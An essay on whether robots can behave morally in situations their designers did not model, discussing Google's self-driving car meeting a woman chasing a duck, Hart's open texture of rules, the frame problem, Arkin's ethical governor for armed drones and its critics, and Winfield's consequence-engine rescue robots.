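# How Robots Behave in Situations Their Programmers Did Not Foresee, and What Testing Can Show

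## What a rule written in advance can and cannot cover

By November 2014, Google's twenty or so self-driving cars had covered 700,000 miles, including nearly every street in Mountain View, California. On one trip, a car met an elderly woman in a motorized wheelchair chasing a duck around the road with a broom, and it stopped, as Johnson reported in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (2014). Chris Urmson, who directed the project, told a conference that he would never have thought of the scene, however long he had, and that the state's drivers' handbook did not cover it, according to Government Technology's *Google Tests Autonomous Cars for Weird Situations on Surface Streets*. John Krafcik, the project's chief executive, said that the engineers had written no code for such a case. By his account in WardsAuto, the car waited until the way was clear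 and then drove on.

Before a robot starts working among people, someone writes its rules or a training process produces them. The robot then meets unmodelled situations, which are situations that its designers did not represent in its rules, training data or tests. Can it still behave morally in them, and how could anyone find out beforehand?

In that question, a robot behaves "morally" if what it does respects the safety and the claims of the people around it. It need not be a moral agent, the kind of thing that has intentions and deserves blame. The woman with the broom had a claim that the car not hit her, and arguably a claim to finish what she was doing with the duck. The car's passengers had claims too, and so did any driver stuck behind it. An observer can judge the car's conduct against all of these without settling what goes on inside it. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) took a similarly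 practical approach in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research. They wanted to use criteria and tests from outside the machine to decide whether a moral design works. Their goal was a robot that breaks the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, rather than an infallible one.

The duck case is weak evidence that robots can cope with unforeseen situations. Waiting was safe and delayed nobody much, so a general habit of caution gave an acceptable answer without a special rule. If an ambulance had been behind the car, waiting would not have been obviously right.

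### Operational and functional morality

Lin and colleagues used a distinction from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, published the same year. A robot is operationally moral if it works in a setting so narrow that its designers can foresee every option it will meet and program a suitable response to each. It does not weigh consequences, work out which of its rules applies, or rank conflicting rules, because the designers have already done so. For example, the designers of a factory arm behind a light beam foresaw one morally important event, a person crossing the beam, and fixed one response, which is to cut the power.

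Functional morality is a machine's capacity to assess moral considerations and respond to them. The machine does some of this assessment itself when a situation arises, rather than having its designers settle everything in advance. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious or responsible for its actions.

Lin and colleagues gave three reasons why operational morality will not be enough for many robots. The first is growing autonomy, by which they meant the capacity to operate in the real world for long periods without outside control. The longer a robot runs alone, the more choices it makes that nobody reviews. Second, robots will meet influences their designers could not anticipate, because the surroundings are complex or because people use the robots in ways they were not built for. Third, the technology is so complex that engineers cannot predict what it will do with new inputs.

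*Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) points out that teams write programs of millions of lines, and no one on the team knows the whole program. Parts of it may then interact in ways that nobody has tested. Letting the robot learn from experience helps it handle novel situations but makes its behavior harder to predict. If engineers could predict what the robot would learn, they would program it in. So even with a complete list of situations, engineers could not be sure what the robot would do in each.

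The 2008 report argued that, in the near future, robots would do specific jobs in limited places, and that programming in the basic relevant rules would be enough to start with. The laws of war looked promising because lawyers had already codified them, and Ronald Arkin was working on armed robots along those lines. But the report also conceded that, as a setting gets more complex, nobody can anticipate every situation soldiers will encounter, and that armies therefore leave much to the soldier's judgement. Both claims can be true, but only if the robot's setting stays simple.

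### Counting the combinations

Suppose a design team describes street scenes by 50 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining, whether a child is within ten metres, and whether the traffic lights are working. Each feature doubles the number of distinct scenes, so 50 features give 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing one scene per second, day and night, would take about 36 million years.

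Running a million simulators side by side would cut the testing time to 36 years, but adding ten more features would raise it to more than 36,000. Excluding impossible scenes, such as snow in a heatwave, would still leave too many to test. If 999 in every 1,000 combinations were impossible, testing the rest at one a second would take about 36,000 years. Each scene also covers only a single moment. A test that follows two successive moments, each with 50 features, has up to 2^100 possible sequences, which is more than 10^30.

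A good reply to this arithmetic is that most of those scenes are morally alike. A car should treat a child in front of it the same way whether the van parked nearby is white or blue. If the right response depends on only k of the n features, testers have to cover 2^k kinds of situation instead of 2^n. With k = 10, that is 1,024 tests, which take about 17 minutes at one per second.

Any sensible test programme relies on this reply, but it is sound only if somebody knows, before the robot goes out, which ten features matter. Two older problems, one from the philosophy of law and one from artificial intelligence, suggest why that is hard to know. Designers would face both problems even if the number of scenes were small.

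### The open texture of rules

A rule that forbids vehicles in a public park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an airplane. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) to distinguish a word's core of settled meaning from a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Someone has to decide whether the rule applies to a case in the penumbra. Logic alone cannot settle the question, because deduction can start only once somebody has classified the thing as a vehicle or not.

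Hart later called this feature of rules their open texture. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he traced it to two handicaps of anyone who makes rules in advance. The first is ignorance of fact. If the world had only a finite number of features, and the rule-maker knew them all and every way they could combine, rules could provide for every possibility. This is the same as the 2^50 problem, except that Hart doesn't specify a number.

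The other handicap is indeterminacy of aim, which more computing power would not fix. In Hart's example of an electric toy car, the people who made the park rule wanted peace and quiet, and they had decided that this mattered more than letting in cars and buses. They had not decided whether to give up some of that quiet for children's pleasure, because they had not thought of the toy. A robot guarding the park gate could have perfect sensors and a perfect dictionary and still find no answer in its instructions, because nobody has yet made the choice the answer depends on.

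A rule-maker can define terms so tightly that no doubt remains, for example by counting any self-propelled object with wheels as a vehicle. Hart objected that this settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". The rule becomes predictable, but it will sometimes require things that its makers would have rejected had they seen the case. Robot programmers are tempted to write such rules because code needs definite conditions.

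A rule can also cause trouble when its words clearly fit the case. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller argued this in his reply to Hart the same year, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958). His counterexample, which Schauer (2008) recounts in a study of the debate, was a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that a rule about vehicles in the park should apply to a monument. By Fuller's argument, the robot at the gate could classify every object correctly and still do the wrong thing, because it would not be considering the rule's purpose.

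Hart thought a rule written in advance works well when one easily identified fact almost always outweighs everything around it. His plainest example is killing, where the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly simple to state. "Do not drive into a person" is a similar rule, and much of robot safety consists of such rules. Where interests compete in unpredictable ways, the law tends to use a looser standard, such as reasonable care. The person on the spot weighs the interests, and a court can correct him afterwards. Hart remarked that stopping, looking and listening before crossing traffic is a small burden, unless a man bleeding to death is on his way to the hospital. An operationally moral robot has no one to make that judgement on the spot, unless its makers connect it by radio to a human operator.

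### The frame problem

Even when a rule and its purpose are clear, the robot still has to notice the fact that makes the rule apply. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery with it, and does so. The bomb is also on the wagon. The robot has this fact stored, but its planning does not connect it with pulling the wagon.

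In Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels*, the designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and it is still working out how the wheels will turn when the bomb goes off. A third robot labels every implication as relevant or irrelevant, and its time runs out while it is still outside the room, adding to its list of things to ignore. Dennett says all three robots suffer from the frame problem, the difficulty of using what one knows in the time available without going through all of it.

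The name "frame problem" comes from a narrower puzzle that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains it with an example. A programmer writes one logical formula for the effect of painting an object and another for the effect of moving it. A computer cannot conclude from these formulas alone that a box painted blue and then carried to the garden is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" for each property that an action leaves unchanged. M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require nearly 100,000. Logicians have since more or less solved this narrow puzzle by finding ways to state a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

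The wider problem of relevance remains unsolved. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, updates the cup's position and leaves the rest of its database unchanged. This is efficient, but wrong if there was a spoon in the cup, because the spoon has moved too. Programmers could tell the robot which facts are relevant to which task, but relevance shifts with context. The fact that the cup can now be filled matters for making tea, while the bare shelf matters for cleaning the cupboard. The robot must therefore recognise the context first, and it can do that only by picking out the relevant features of the scene. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, saw this as an infinite regress.

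The argument may not fully apply to robots that do not store the world as a list of sentences. Much of robotics now relies on foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then use to interpret scenes and plan actions. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) credits language models with helping robots adapt and operate safely in novel situations. *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (2026) finds the flexibility of language models most valuable in open environments, where designers can hardly list every task before deployment.

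In a small experiment, Oka (2025), *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 language models on the frame problem. Each model received ten facts about a city, including that an old café stood on the street, mimosa was in bloom, and an apartment building could collapse at any moment. The models had to plan a walk to the library, explain which facts they could ignore, and revise the route when a path near the café closed. Over five runs each, several commercial models scored consistently high, while results among the open models varied.

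This is fair evidence against the old suspicion that no program could tell relevant from irrelevant information in ordinary prose. It is weaker evidence about robots, because Oka supplied ten facts, already in words, and set no time limit. Dennett's robots had to find the bomb among everything else they had on file, just as a car has to find the child among everything its cameras record.

### Which situations count as the same

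The testers replied to the arithmetic that they need only one test for each kind of situation that differs morally. They could reasonably put the woman with the broom under "person moving unpredictably in the road", with "slow down and wait" as the response, and a category like this may be why the car did well. But a police officer waving traffic past a crash can look much the same on camera, and waiting is the wrong response to her. Categories broad enough to cover unforeseen situations also group together situations that need different responses, and narrowing the categories to separate them leaves some unforeseen situations uncovered.

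Situations that call for different responses can look alike. Lin and colleagues imagined a robot that has been ordered to let no human come to harm and sees a surgeon bend over a wounded soldier with a knife. A murderer would make some of the same movements. Telling the two apart takes a good grasp of the setting, of when a rule allows exceptions, and of how people think. Lin and colleagues thought this recognition problem was perhaps the biggest challenge for any rule-based design.

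Whether two situations count as alike also depends on the terms used to describe them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point with a joke that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. He defined every particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Flicking the refrigerator's switch then changes every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things as they were. Nobody would design a robot around fridgeons, but a team that chooses 50 features has made the same sort of choice. Every test it builds from those features depends on that choice, so if a fifty-first feature matters, running all 2^50 combinations will not reveal it.

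The software may also process two scenes differently even when any person would judge them alike, because of a shadow, a sensor angle or an interaction between two parts of the program that no one engineer understands. A pass in one scene is then weak evidence that the robot would pass in the other. Testers need to cover the kinds of situation that differ morally and also the kinds that the software treats differently, and no one has written down a list of the second. This gap seems the more serious one, since moral common sense helps a good deal in identifying the first kind but gives no guidance on the second.

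Both lists also go out of date. Hart observed that human invention and natural processes keep producing new variants of familiar things, and parks like the one in his example now have electric scooters and delivery robots. People also change how they behave around robots. A pedestrian who has learned that driverless cars always yield may step out where she would once have waited, and the cars then encounter behaviour that was absent when their makers tested them.

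### How engineers limit the problem

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the system and the specification itself do what is needed in the real setting. A car whose specification requires it to stop for any obstacle can pass verification, but validation should reveal that stopping on a railway crossing is the worst thing to do. Open texture is chiefly a problem for validation, because the fault lies in what the rule requires.

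The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and hours, in which a system is meant to work. Engineers use it to keep the setting simple. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses the term in its autonomous vehicle rules, which it updated in April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the revision the most significant since 2018. Under the rules, a manufacturer sets out a safety case, a structured argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, this argument may describe, among other things, how testing covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". The rule's definition of a safety case does not explain how to show that testing covers the unknown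 ones.

A fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping, pulling over or asking a person. For cars, the California DMV defines it more narrowly, as the response to a relevant system failure or to leaving the operational design domain. An automated fallback ends in a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash.

In remote assistance, people at a distance respond to queries from a vehicle or suggest a course, but do not drive it. Under California's rules, someone who steers or brakes a vehicle from a distance in real time is a remote driver. In an industry best practice from AVSC (2023), the vehicle requests remote assistance when it meets circumstances its designers did not build it to handle.

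Fallback and remote assistance come close to giving the robot Hart's person on the spot, but something has to trigger them. An operational design domain lists roads, weather and hours, not every event that can happen on those roads. A woman can chase a duck across a Mountain View street that is well inside the domain while every sensor is working, so neither of California's two conditions for a fallback is necessarily met. The software itself has to detect that the scene is strange, as Urmson said the car must be able to do. If it misclassifies an unmodelled scene as a familiar one, the car drives on under the rule for the familiar scene and doesn't request help.

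## Arkin's ethical governor for armed drones, 2009

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed writing the laws of war into the software of an armed robot, and the US Army Research Office paid for the work. By 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan had built a prototype "ethical governor". It sits between the controller that proposes an attack and the hardware that releases the weapon, and it can block the attack. They named it after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits.

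An armed drone is a favourable case for rules written in advance, because the governor could draw on codified law and had only one kind of action to check. Its procedure is also short enough to follow from end to end, so readers can see where an unmodelled situation would pass its checks.

### From camera to weapon

The drone's perception system assigns each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, people set a threshold, τ, for each class. If λ is below τ, the drone is not allowed to attack, though it could manoeuvre for a better look.

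Each time the controller proposes to fire, another module turns this information, along with the mission's maps and orders, into a new set of logical assertions, which are true-or-false statements such as "the target is within the kill zone". The kill zone is an area where the mission allows attacks.

The governor then compares the assertions with a stored list of constraints, each either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in the drone's long-term memory, and the design requires two people's permission to change them. The rules of engagement, a commander's orders about when to use force, go into short-term memory for each mission.

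The governor tests the prohibitions before anything else, and every one of them must come out false. It then tests the obligations, at least one of which must come out true. Finally it looks for a proportionate way to attack. If D means that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty, F1 to Fm are the prohibitions, O1 to On are the obligations, and A means that the governor has found an acceptable weapon and release position, the whole rule is:

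fire only if D AND (not F1) AND … AND (not Fm) AND (O1 OR … OR On) AND A

If any requirement is not met, the drone holds its fire. This rule is stricter than the law because the drone may attack a lawful target only if its orders require the attack. Arkin (2014), in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, stresses that permission alone is not enough.

The search for a proportionate attack starts with the most effective weapon. The governor tries every release position that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm to people and buildings. It then checks a table to see whether the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5, justifies that much harm. A rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows a low level, and 5 allows even a high level. If the harm is too great, the governor repeats the search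 with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the drone does not fire.

### The cemetery and the convoy

In one of the two tests the designers described in detail, a drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a kill zone. The scene resembles a real event in Afghanistan in July 2006, which Arkin lists among his example scenarios. CBS News reported that US forces watched a group of Taliban insurgents and considered attacking, but determined that the group was in a cemetery, probably holding a funeral. NBC News reported that officers had wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone, but that the rules of engagement prohibited it.

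The designers had set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop. The relevant assertions were that the target was in the kill zone, that the drone had "discriminated" it (identified it with enough certainty), that it was a muster, or gathering of soldiers, and that it was near a cultural landmark. One stored prohibition, which comes from the ban on attacking cultural property, has this logical form:

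TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both conditions were true, so the prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack. The drone went back to its mission, and the governor reported which constraint had prohibited the attack.

The governor produced the right outcome because its designers had classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks, not because the soldiers were at a funeral. It would have protected the same soldiers if they had gone there to hide ammunition.

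The other test put an enemy convoy in a second kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The governor was under an obligation to engage enemy convoys, so it searched for a way to attack. It rejected release positions for a 500-pound guided bomb where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and found one that spared both. No position removed all danger to civilians. The one it chose could kill the people in the taxi, which the table allowed because the convoy had a military necessity of 2.

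A smaller weapon might have spared them. By the designers' figures, the bomb could hurt noncombatants up to 2,000 feet away, and a Hellfire missile only up to 20 feet. But the bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy, against 20 percent for the missile. The algorithm stops at the first weapon whose harm is tolerable, so it had no reason to try the missile. This fits poorly with double intention, a principle the designers took from the philosopher Michael Walzer. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues later explained in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* that under this principle a soldier must actively try to keep civilian casualties as low as possible and accept the disadvantages of doing so.

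Both tests ran in MissionLab, a simulator from Arkin's laboratory. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), presented simulated scenarios and videos of them as the results. The designers wrote both the scenes and the rules, and the weapon figures and the table of acceptable damage were hypothetical. The tests are reasonable verification but give almost no validation, because the people who chose the scenes already knew which assertions the software could generate.

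### A truce in an open field

In a hypothetical variation of the cemetery case, the soldiers are standing in an open field inside the kill zone, far from any landmark. They have come to hand back the other side's dead under a truce that two local commanders agreed that morning. Attacking them would be a betrayal and would probably end any chance of another truce.

Suppose the drone's perception is perfect, and the targets really are enemy soldiers in the kill zone. The governor has the same assertions as before, minus the one about the landmark. One of the landmark prohibition's two conditions is now false, so the prohibition no longer applies. Of the other prohibitions the designers published, one covers targets outside the mission boundaries and another covers hospitals, and neither applies here. The prototype contained more prohibitions, but unless one of them covers truces, the attack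 passes this stage. If the orders include an obligation to engage enemy musters, like the one for convoys, the attack passes that stage too. No civilians or buildings are nearby to make the attack disproportionate, so the drone fires.

A programmer could easily add a constraint about truces, although someone would also have to tell the drone that a truce existed. That would fix this example but not the next unforeseen one, because the governor can protect people only for reasons that somebody has already turned into an assertion. This is an example of Hart's first handicap of rule-makers, ignorance of fact.

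An error of perception is a different kind of failure. If the drone mistook farmers for soldiers, or failed to see the gravestones, the governor would reason correctly from false assertions. Better sensors and a higher certainty threshold would help, but only up to a point. Even if the certainty figures are accurate, a target that just reaches a threshold of 0.95 has a one in twenty chance of being something else. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan stated as a major assumption of their research that accurate target discrimination would become possible despite the confusion of battle.

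Even if that assumption holds, the drone could identify the soldiers in the field with 99.9 percent certainty and still do the wrong thing, because λ measures only confidence that they are soldiers, not whether anything else about the situation matters. No other part of the procedure measures how unusual a situation is. The threshold therefore gives some protection when an unfamiliar scene confuses the sensors, but none when the sensors read it correctly.

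### Better than human soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that armed robots need only obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and that this is a low standard. His main evidence is a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Despite their ethical training, 28 percent of soldiers and 31 percent of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond.

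That last finding is the most relevant to unmodelled situations, because it suggests that people often don't know what to do in them either. Arkin thinks robots could eventually do better for several reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It has no anger or fear, and engineers can give it better sensors than human eyes and ears. It can combine information from many sources quickly, and it need not distort new information to fit prior expectations. A robot working alongside soldiers might also discourage them from committing crimes that it could report.

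Where people die because soldiers are frightened or vengeful, a machine without fear or a wish for revenge could save lives even if it made some mistakes of its own. But the Surgeon General's survey provides data only on soldiers, and nobody had measured how often such a robot would wrongly attack, because none existed. Suppose that soldiers wrongly attack in 2 of every 100 encounters, always out of anger. A robot that removed all of those attacks would still be worse if gaps in its rules led it to wrongly attack in 3 of every 100. Every copy of the software would also have the same gaps, so the same mistake could recur wherever the situation did.

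It is also unclear whether behaving more ethically than human soldiers would be enough. Arkin's project included an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and members of the public, and 66 percent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the survey is a poor guide to public opinion, but its respondents were not hostile to robots.

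### What Sharkey and Fleischman objected to

The British roboticist Noel Sharkey wants a ban on robots that select and kill human targets. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) criticizes Arkin's design as a "back-end system" because it depends on information from perception systems that nobody had yet developed. Arkin in effect agrees, since he lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the daunting problems that remain. The 2009 prototype had a small logic interpreter, written in the programming language Lisp, so Sharkey goes too far in saying that the system has no inference engine. His complaint that it has no method for resolving conflicts between laws in novel situations is stronger, because the interpreter can apply only the constraints that people have given it.

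Sharkey also separates two problems of proportionality. The easy one is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce the damage. In his example, with software that does this, a strike near a school of 200 children might kill 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all, given what the attack would achieve and the harm it would do.

The convoy scenario supports him on this point. The governor chose a release position, but people had already given the convoy a military necessity of 2, and others had decided how much harm a 2 could justify. If the convoy's importance changed during the flight, the rating would stay at 2 unless a person intervened. Arkin's 2014 slides still list assessing military necessity in the field as an open research question. The governor does some reasoning itself, but its morality is mostly operational and very little of it is functional.

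Sharkey thinks words like "ethical" hide this. Arkin also modelled guilt in the robot as a number that rises with each violation people report to it. When the number passes a set limit, the weapons stop working. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and would rather call it a weapons disabler. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, his later article with Lucy Suchman, asks how anyone could specify "humaneness" in a program and then match it to an open-ended range of situations.

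In *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, William Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, concludes that Arkin's goal is impossible. He starts from an argument by Anne Gerdes and Peter Øhrstrøm, who drew on the logician A. N. Prior. They argued that a formal system that captured all moral reasoning would need a complete description of the moral rules and of every relevant aspect of the situation, which only a god could have. They still thought it might be possible to formalize important parts of ethics for a specific context. Fleischman replies that combat changes too fast to be a closed context of that kind.

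This is a good argument that no governor can be right every time, but it doesn't refute Arkin's comparison with human soldiers, who don't have a complete description of the situation either. To refute that, Fleischman would need to show that soldiers cope better than the software when something is missing from the description. That seems likely in the truce example, where any soldier who had heard about the truce would understand what it meant without a new rule. It is less obvious for a frightened soldier at a checkpoint at night.

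Arkin and Fleischman draw opposite lessons from the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed all 290 people aboard. Arkin argues that people under stress ignored evidence that did not fit their expectations, a mistake a robot could avoid. Fleischman mainly blames a software fault. By his account, the ship's combat system gave the climbing airliner a label that had recently belonged to a descending fighter jet, and the crew believed the computer. If both accounts are partly right, taking the crew out would have eliminated their bias, but also the last people who could have noticed the fault.

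### Arkin's retreat to narrow missions

Arkin claims less in his replies than he seemed to in the early papers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls the research "baby-steps" and says that it has produced nothing ready for the field. He supports a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards, but considers a ban premature because research might show that they protect civilians. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier to building robots that behave more ethically than people, and adds that they would not need the full range of human moral faculties to do so.

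The robots could do without those faculties because of what Arkin calls bounded morality. In his reply to Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he defines this as keeping to moral standards in the situations a system's designers planned for, but not more generally. He would limit the robots to specialized missions, such as countering snipers, clearing rooms or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarized zone. They would fight in wars between states rather than against insurgents, so that they met fewer civilians, and would work alongside soldiers instead of replacing them.

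This is an operational design domain for ethics, and it is Arkin's best answer. Some critics of these weapons take it seriously. In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, though he still thinks such targeting is ethically wrong in some way.

However, the domain that Arkin recommends excludes the governor's best-known success, the funeral, which came from a war against insurgents. The bounds also make surprises rarer but don't rule them out, as with the duck in Mountain View. Refugees can walk into a demilitarized zone, and a family may be in a room that soldiers want to clear.

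### When holding fire is not safe

A robot that cannot recognise every strange situation might still do something harmless whenever it is in doubt, which for the governor means not firing. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay in Dakota Digital Review, emphasises this default. It accepts that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, but points out that an Arkin-type robot holds its fire when it is unsure about the target or the rules. The essay also admits that another military could build the robot with the opposite default.

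The default covers some situations the programmers did not model. If a scene is so odd that certainty drops below the threshold, or that no obligation applies, the drone does nothing. The default does not help when a strange scene satisfies a broad obligation such as "engage enemy convoys", as in the truce example, because certainty then stays above the threshold.

Even when the default works, it may not be safe. A drone that holds fire over an empty road usually loses only a target that someone can look for again. But the same essay also suggests using armed autonomous vehicles to escort aid convoys. Imagine gunmen firing on the aid trucks from beside a shrine. The escort correctly identifies the gunmen and the cultural landmark, then applies the same prohibition that protected the funeral. As printed, that prohibition has no exception for people shooting from a landmark, so the escort holds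 fire and the drivers die. A robot sent to stop a sniper could fail the people it was protecting in the same way. Arkin is right that a robot need not defend itself, but in these missions its restraint puts other people at risk.

Arkin's design has a partial remedy, which Paul Hyman described in Communications of the ACM. If the robot refuses to fire, the software displays the reason to the operator. Two people can then authorize the attack, and military lawyers receive a message so they can review it afterwards. This lets people use their own judgement when the rules are wrong, and requiring two signatures discourages abuse. But an override takes time and a working radio link, and drivers under fire may not have either.

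There is still good reason to prefer restraint, because a wrongful shot cannot be undone, whereas after a wrongful refusal to fire, someone else can sometimes act if they are present and have the means. Not firing is therefore a sound default for a drone whose targets can be attacked later, but a poor one for a robot that people rely on for protection.

### What became of the project

The Army granted Arkin $300,000 over three years, less than he had received for any earlier defence project. He submitted the finished work and, as he told Hyman, got "little or no feedback". He could not say whether the Defense Department meant to use it. By 2014 he was applying the ethical architecture to healthcare for people with Parkinson's disease, with money from the National Science Foundation. He also listed groups in the United States, Britain, France and New Zealand that were doing related work on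 ethical constraints. He still counted benchmarks and evaluation methods for ethical machines among the open problems.

About fifteen years after the first tests, Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Penn State and Lockheed Martin reused the convoy, the hospital and the taxi as a test case. With funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, they proposed a way to score an autonomous weapon's readiness for a particular mission. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means minimal compliance with the law, and higher numbers mean improvements on that. Optional letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. A scenario generator produces many variants of the mission, and the testers score the weapon's behavior in each one.

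Generating many variants of a mission is an advance on writing two scenes by hand. A weapon that spares the hospital in one layout might hit it when the convoy is a few hundred feet further west, and testing many variants could expose that. But the generator can vary only what people have listed in the mission description. It can move the taxi, for example, but it could add a truce only if someone had thought to include one.

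## The Bristol rescue robots, 2014 to 2018

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, tried having a robot predict what each of its possible actions would do to the people nearby, instead of giving it a list of prohibitions as Arkin had. His team then had to specify what counts as harm, but did not have to list every arrangement of people and hazards in which harm might occur.

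In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu called the predicting part a "consequence engine". It is a simulator that models the robot, its surroundings and anyone else moving in them. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates the action and everyone else's likely movements, then scores how the robot and the people end up. Separate logic compares the scores. All this runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. Winfield explained on the robotics website Robohub that the engine rules out bad actions and leaves the steering to the controller.

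This gives the robot a little functional morality, since it predicts, as it operates, whether someone is about to get hurt. Its designers still decide which outcomes are bad and how bad each one is.

### Why the robot chooses a collision

In Winfield's example, a robot and a person are both moving towards a hole in the ground. The robot can do four things, and the engine scores each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A low-speed collision scores 4.

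| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

A robot programmed to protect only itself would turn left or stand still. Winfield's rule has two parts. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the person. The person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the second part applies, and "ahead right" has the lowest score. The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole. Its own score for this action is 4, although it could have had a 0.

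In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) also describes this as the action with the lowest combined score. The totals are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so minimising the total selects the same action here, but it is a different principle from the printed rule. If the designers had scored a collision at 6 for each party, its total would be 12. A robot that minimised the total would then let the person fall, while one following the printed rule would still choose the collision.

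The printed rule also fails in an ordinary case, even with only four actions and one hazard. Suppose the person is standing still to the robot's right, well clear of the hole. Her scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. They are unequal, so the second part of the rule applies. That part does not protect the robot, and it allows any action that scores 0 for her, including driving straight into the hole. The real robots used a more elaborate calculation, so they would not necessarily have driven in.

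### Three trials in a small arena

The team used e-pucks, which are small mobile robots. Robot A had the consequence engine, and Robot H stood in for the human. Robot H drove straight ahead and swerved around obstacles, but it could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres. An overhead camera system tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulator because the e-puck's own computer was too weak.

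The engine started again every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Each action was a destination on a grid of 30 points around the hole and A's goal. The software used scores instead of applying the two-part rule directly. It scored each point for how near it was to A's goal and, when H was in danger, added a stronger score for moving towards H.

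In the first trial, A was alone, and the straight line to its goal ran through the hole. A went around the hole every time. In the second trial, H headed for the hole. Every time, A left its course and got in H's way. H's obstacle avoidance turned H aside, and A went on to its goal. Winfield and colleagues don't state how many times they ran either trial.

When the team began writing the paper, Winfield recalled on his blog, they felt it needed something more than "we built it and it works just fine". So they added a second stand-in, H2, and started H and H2 at equal distances from the hole. They kept A's starting point and goal the same and gave it no rule for choosing between the two. In 33 runs, A saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times, and neither 14 times. The published paper reports these results as at least one rescue in about 58 percent of runs and two in 9 percent.

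### Why it saved neither

Winfield said there was clearly time to save one of them. In the videos, A started towards one stand-in and then almost at once turned towards the other. He called this dithering, and conceded to a reader that saying the robot changed its mind took "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence".

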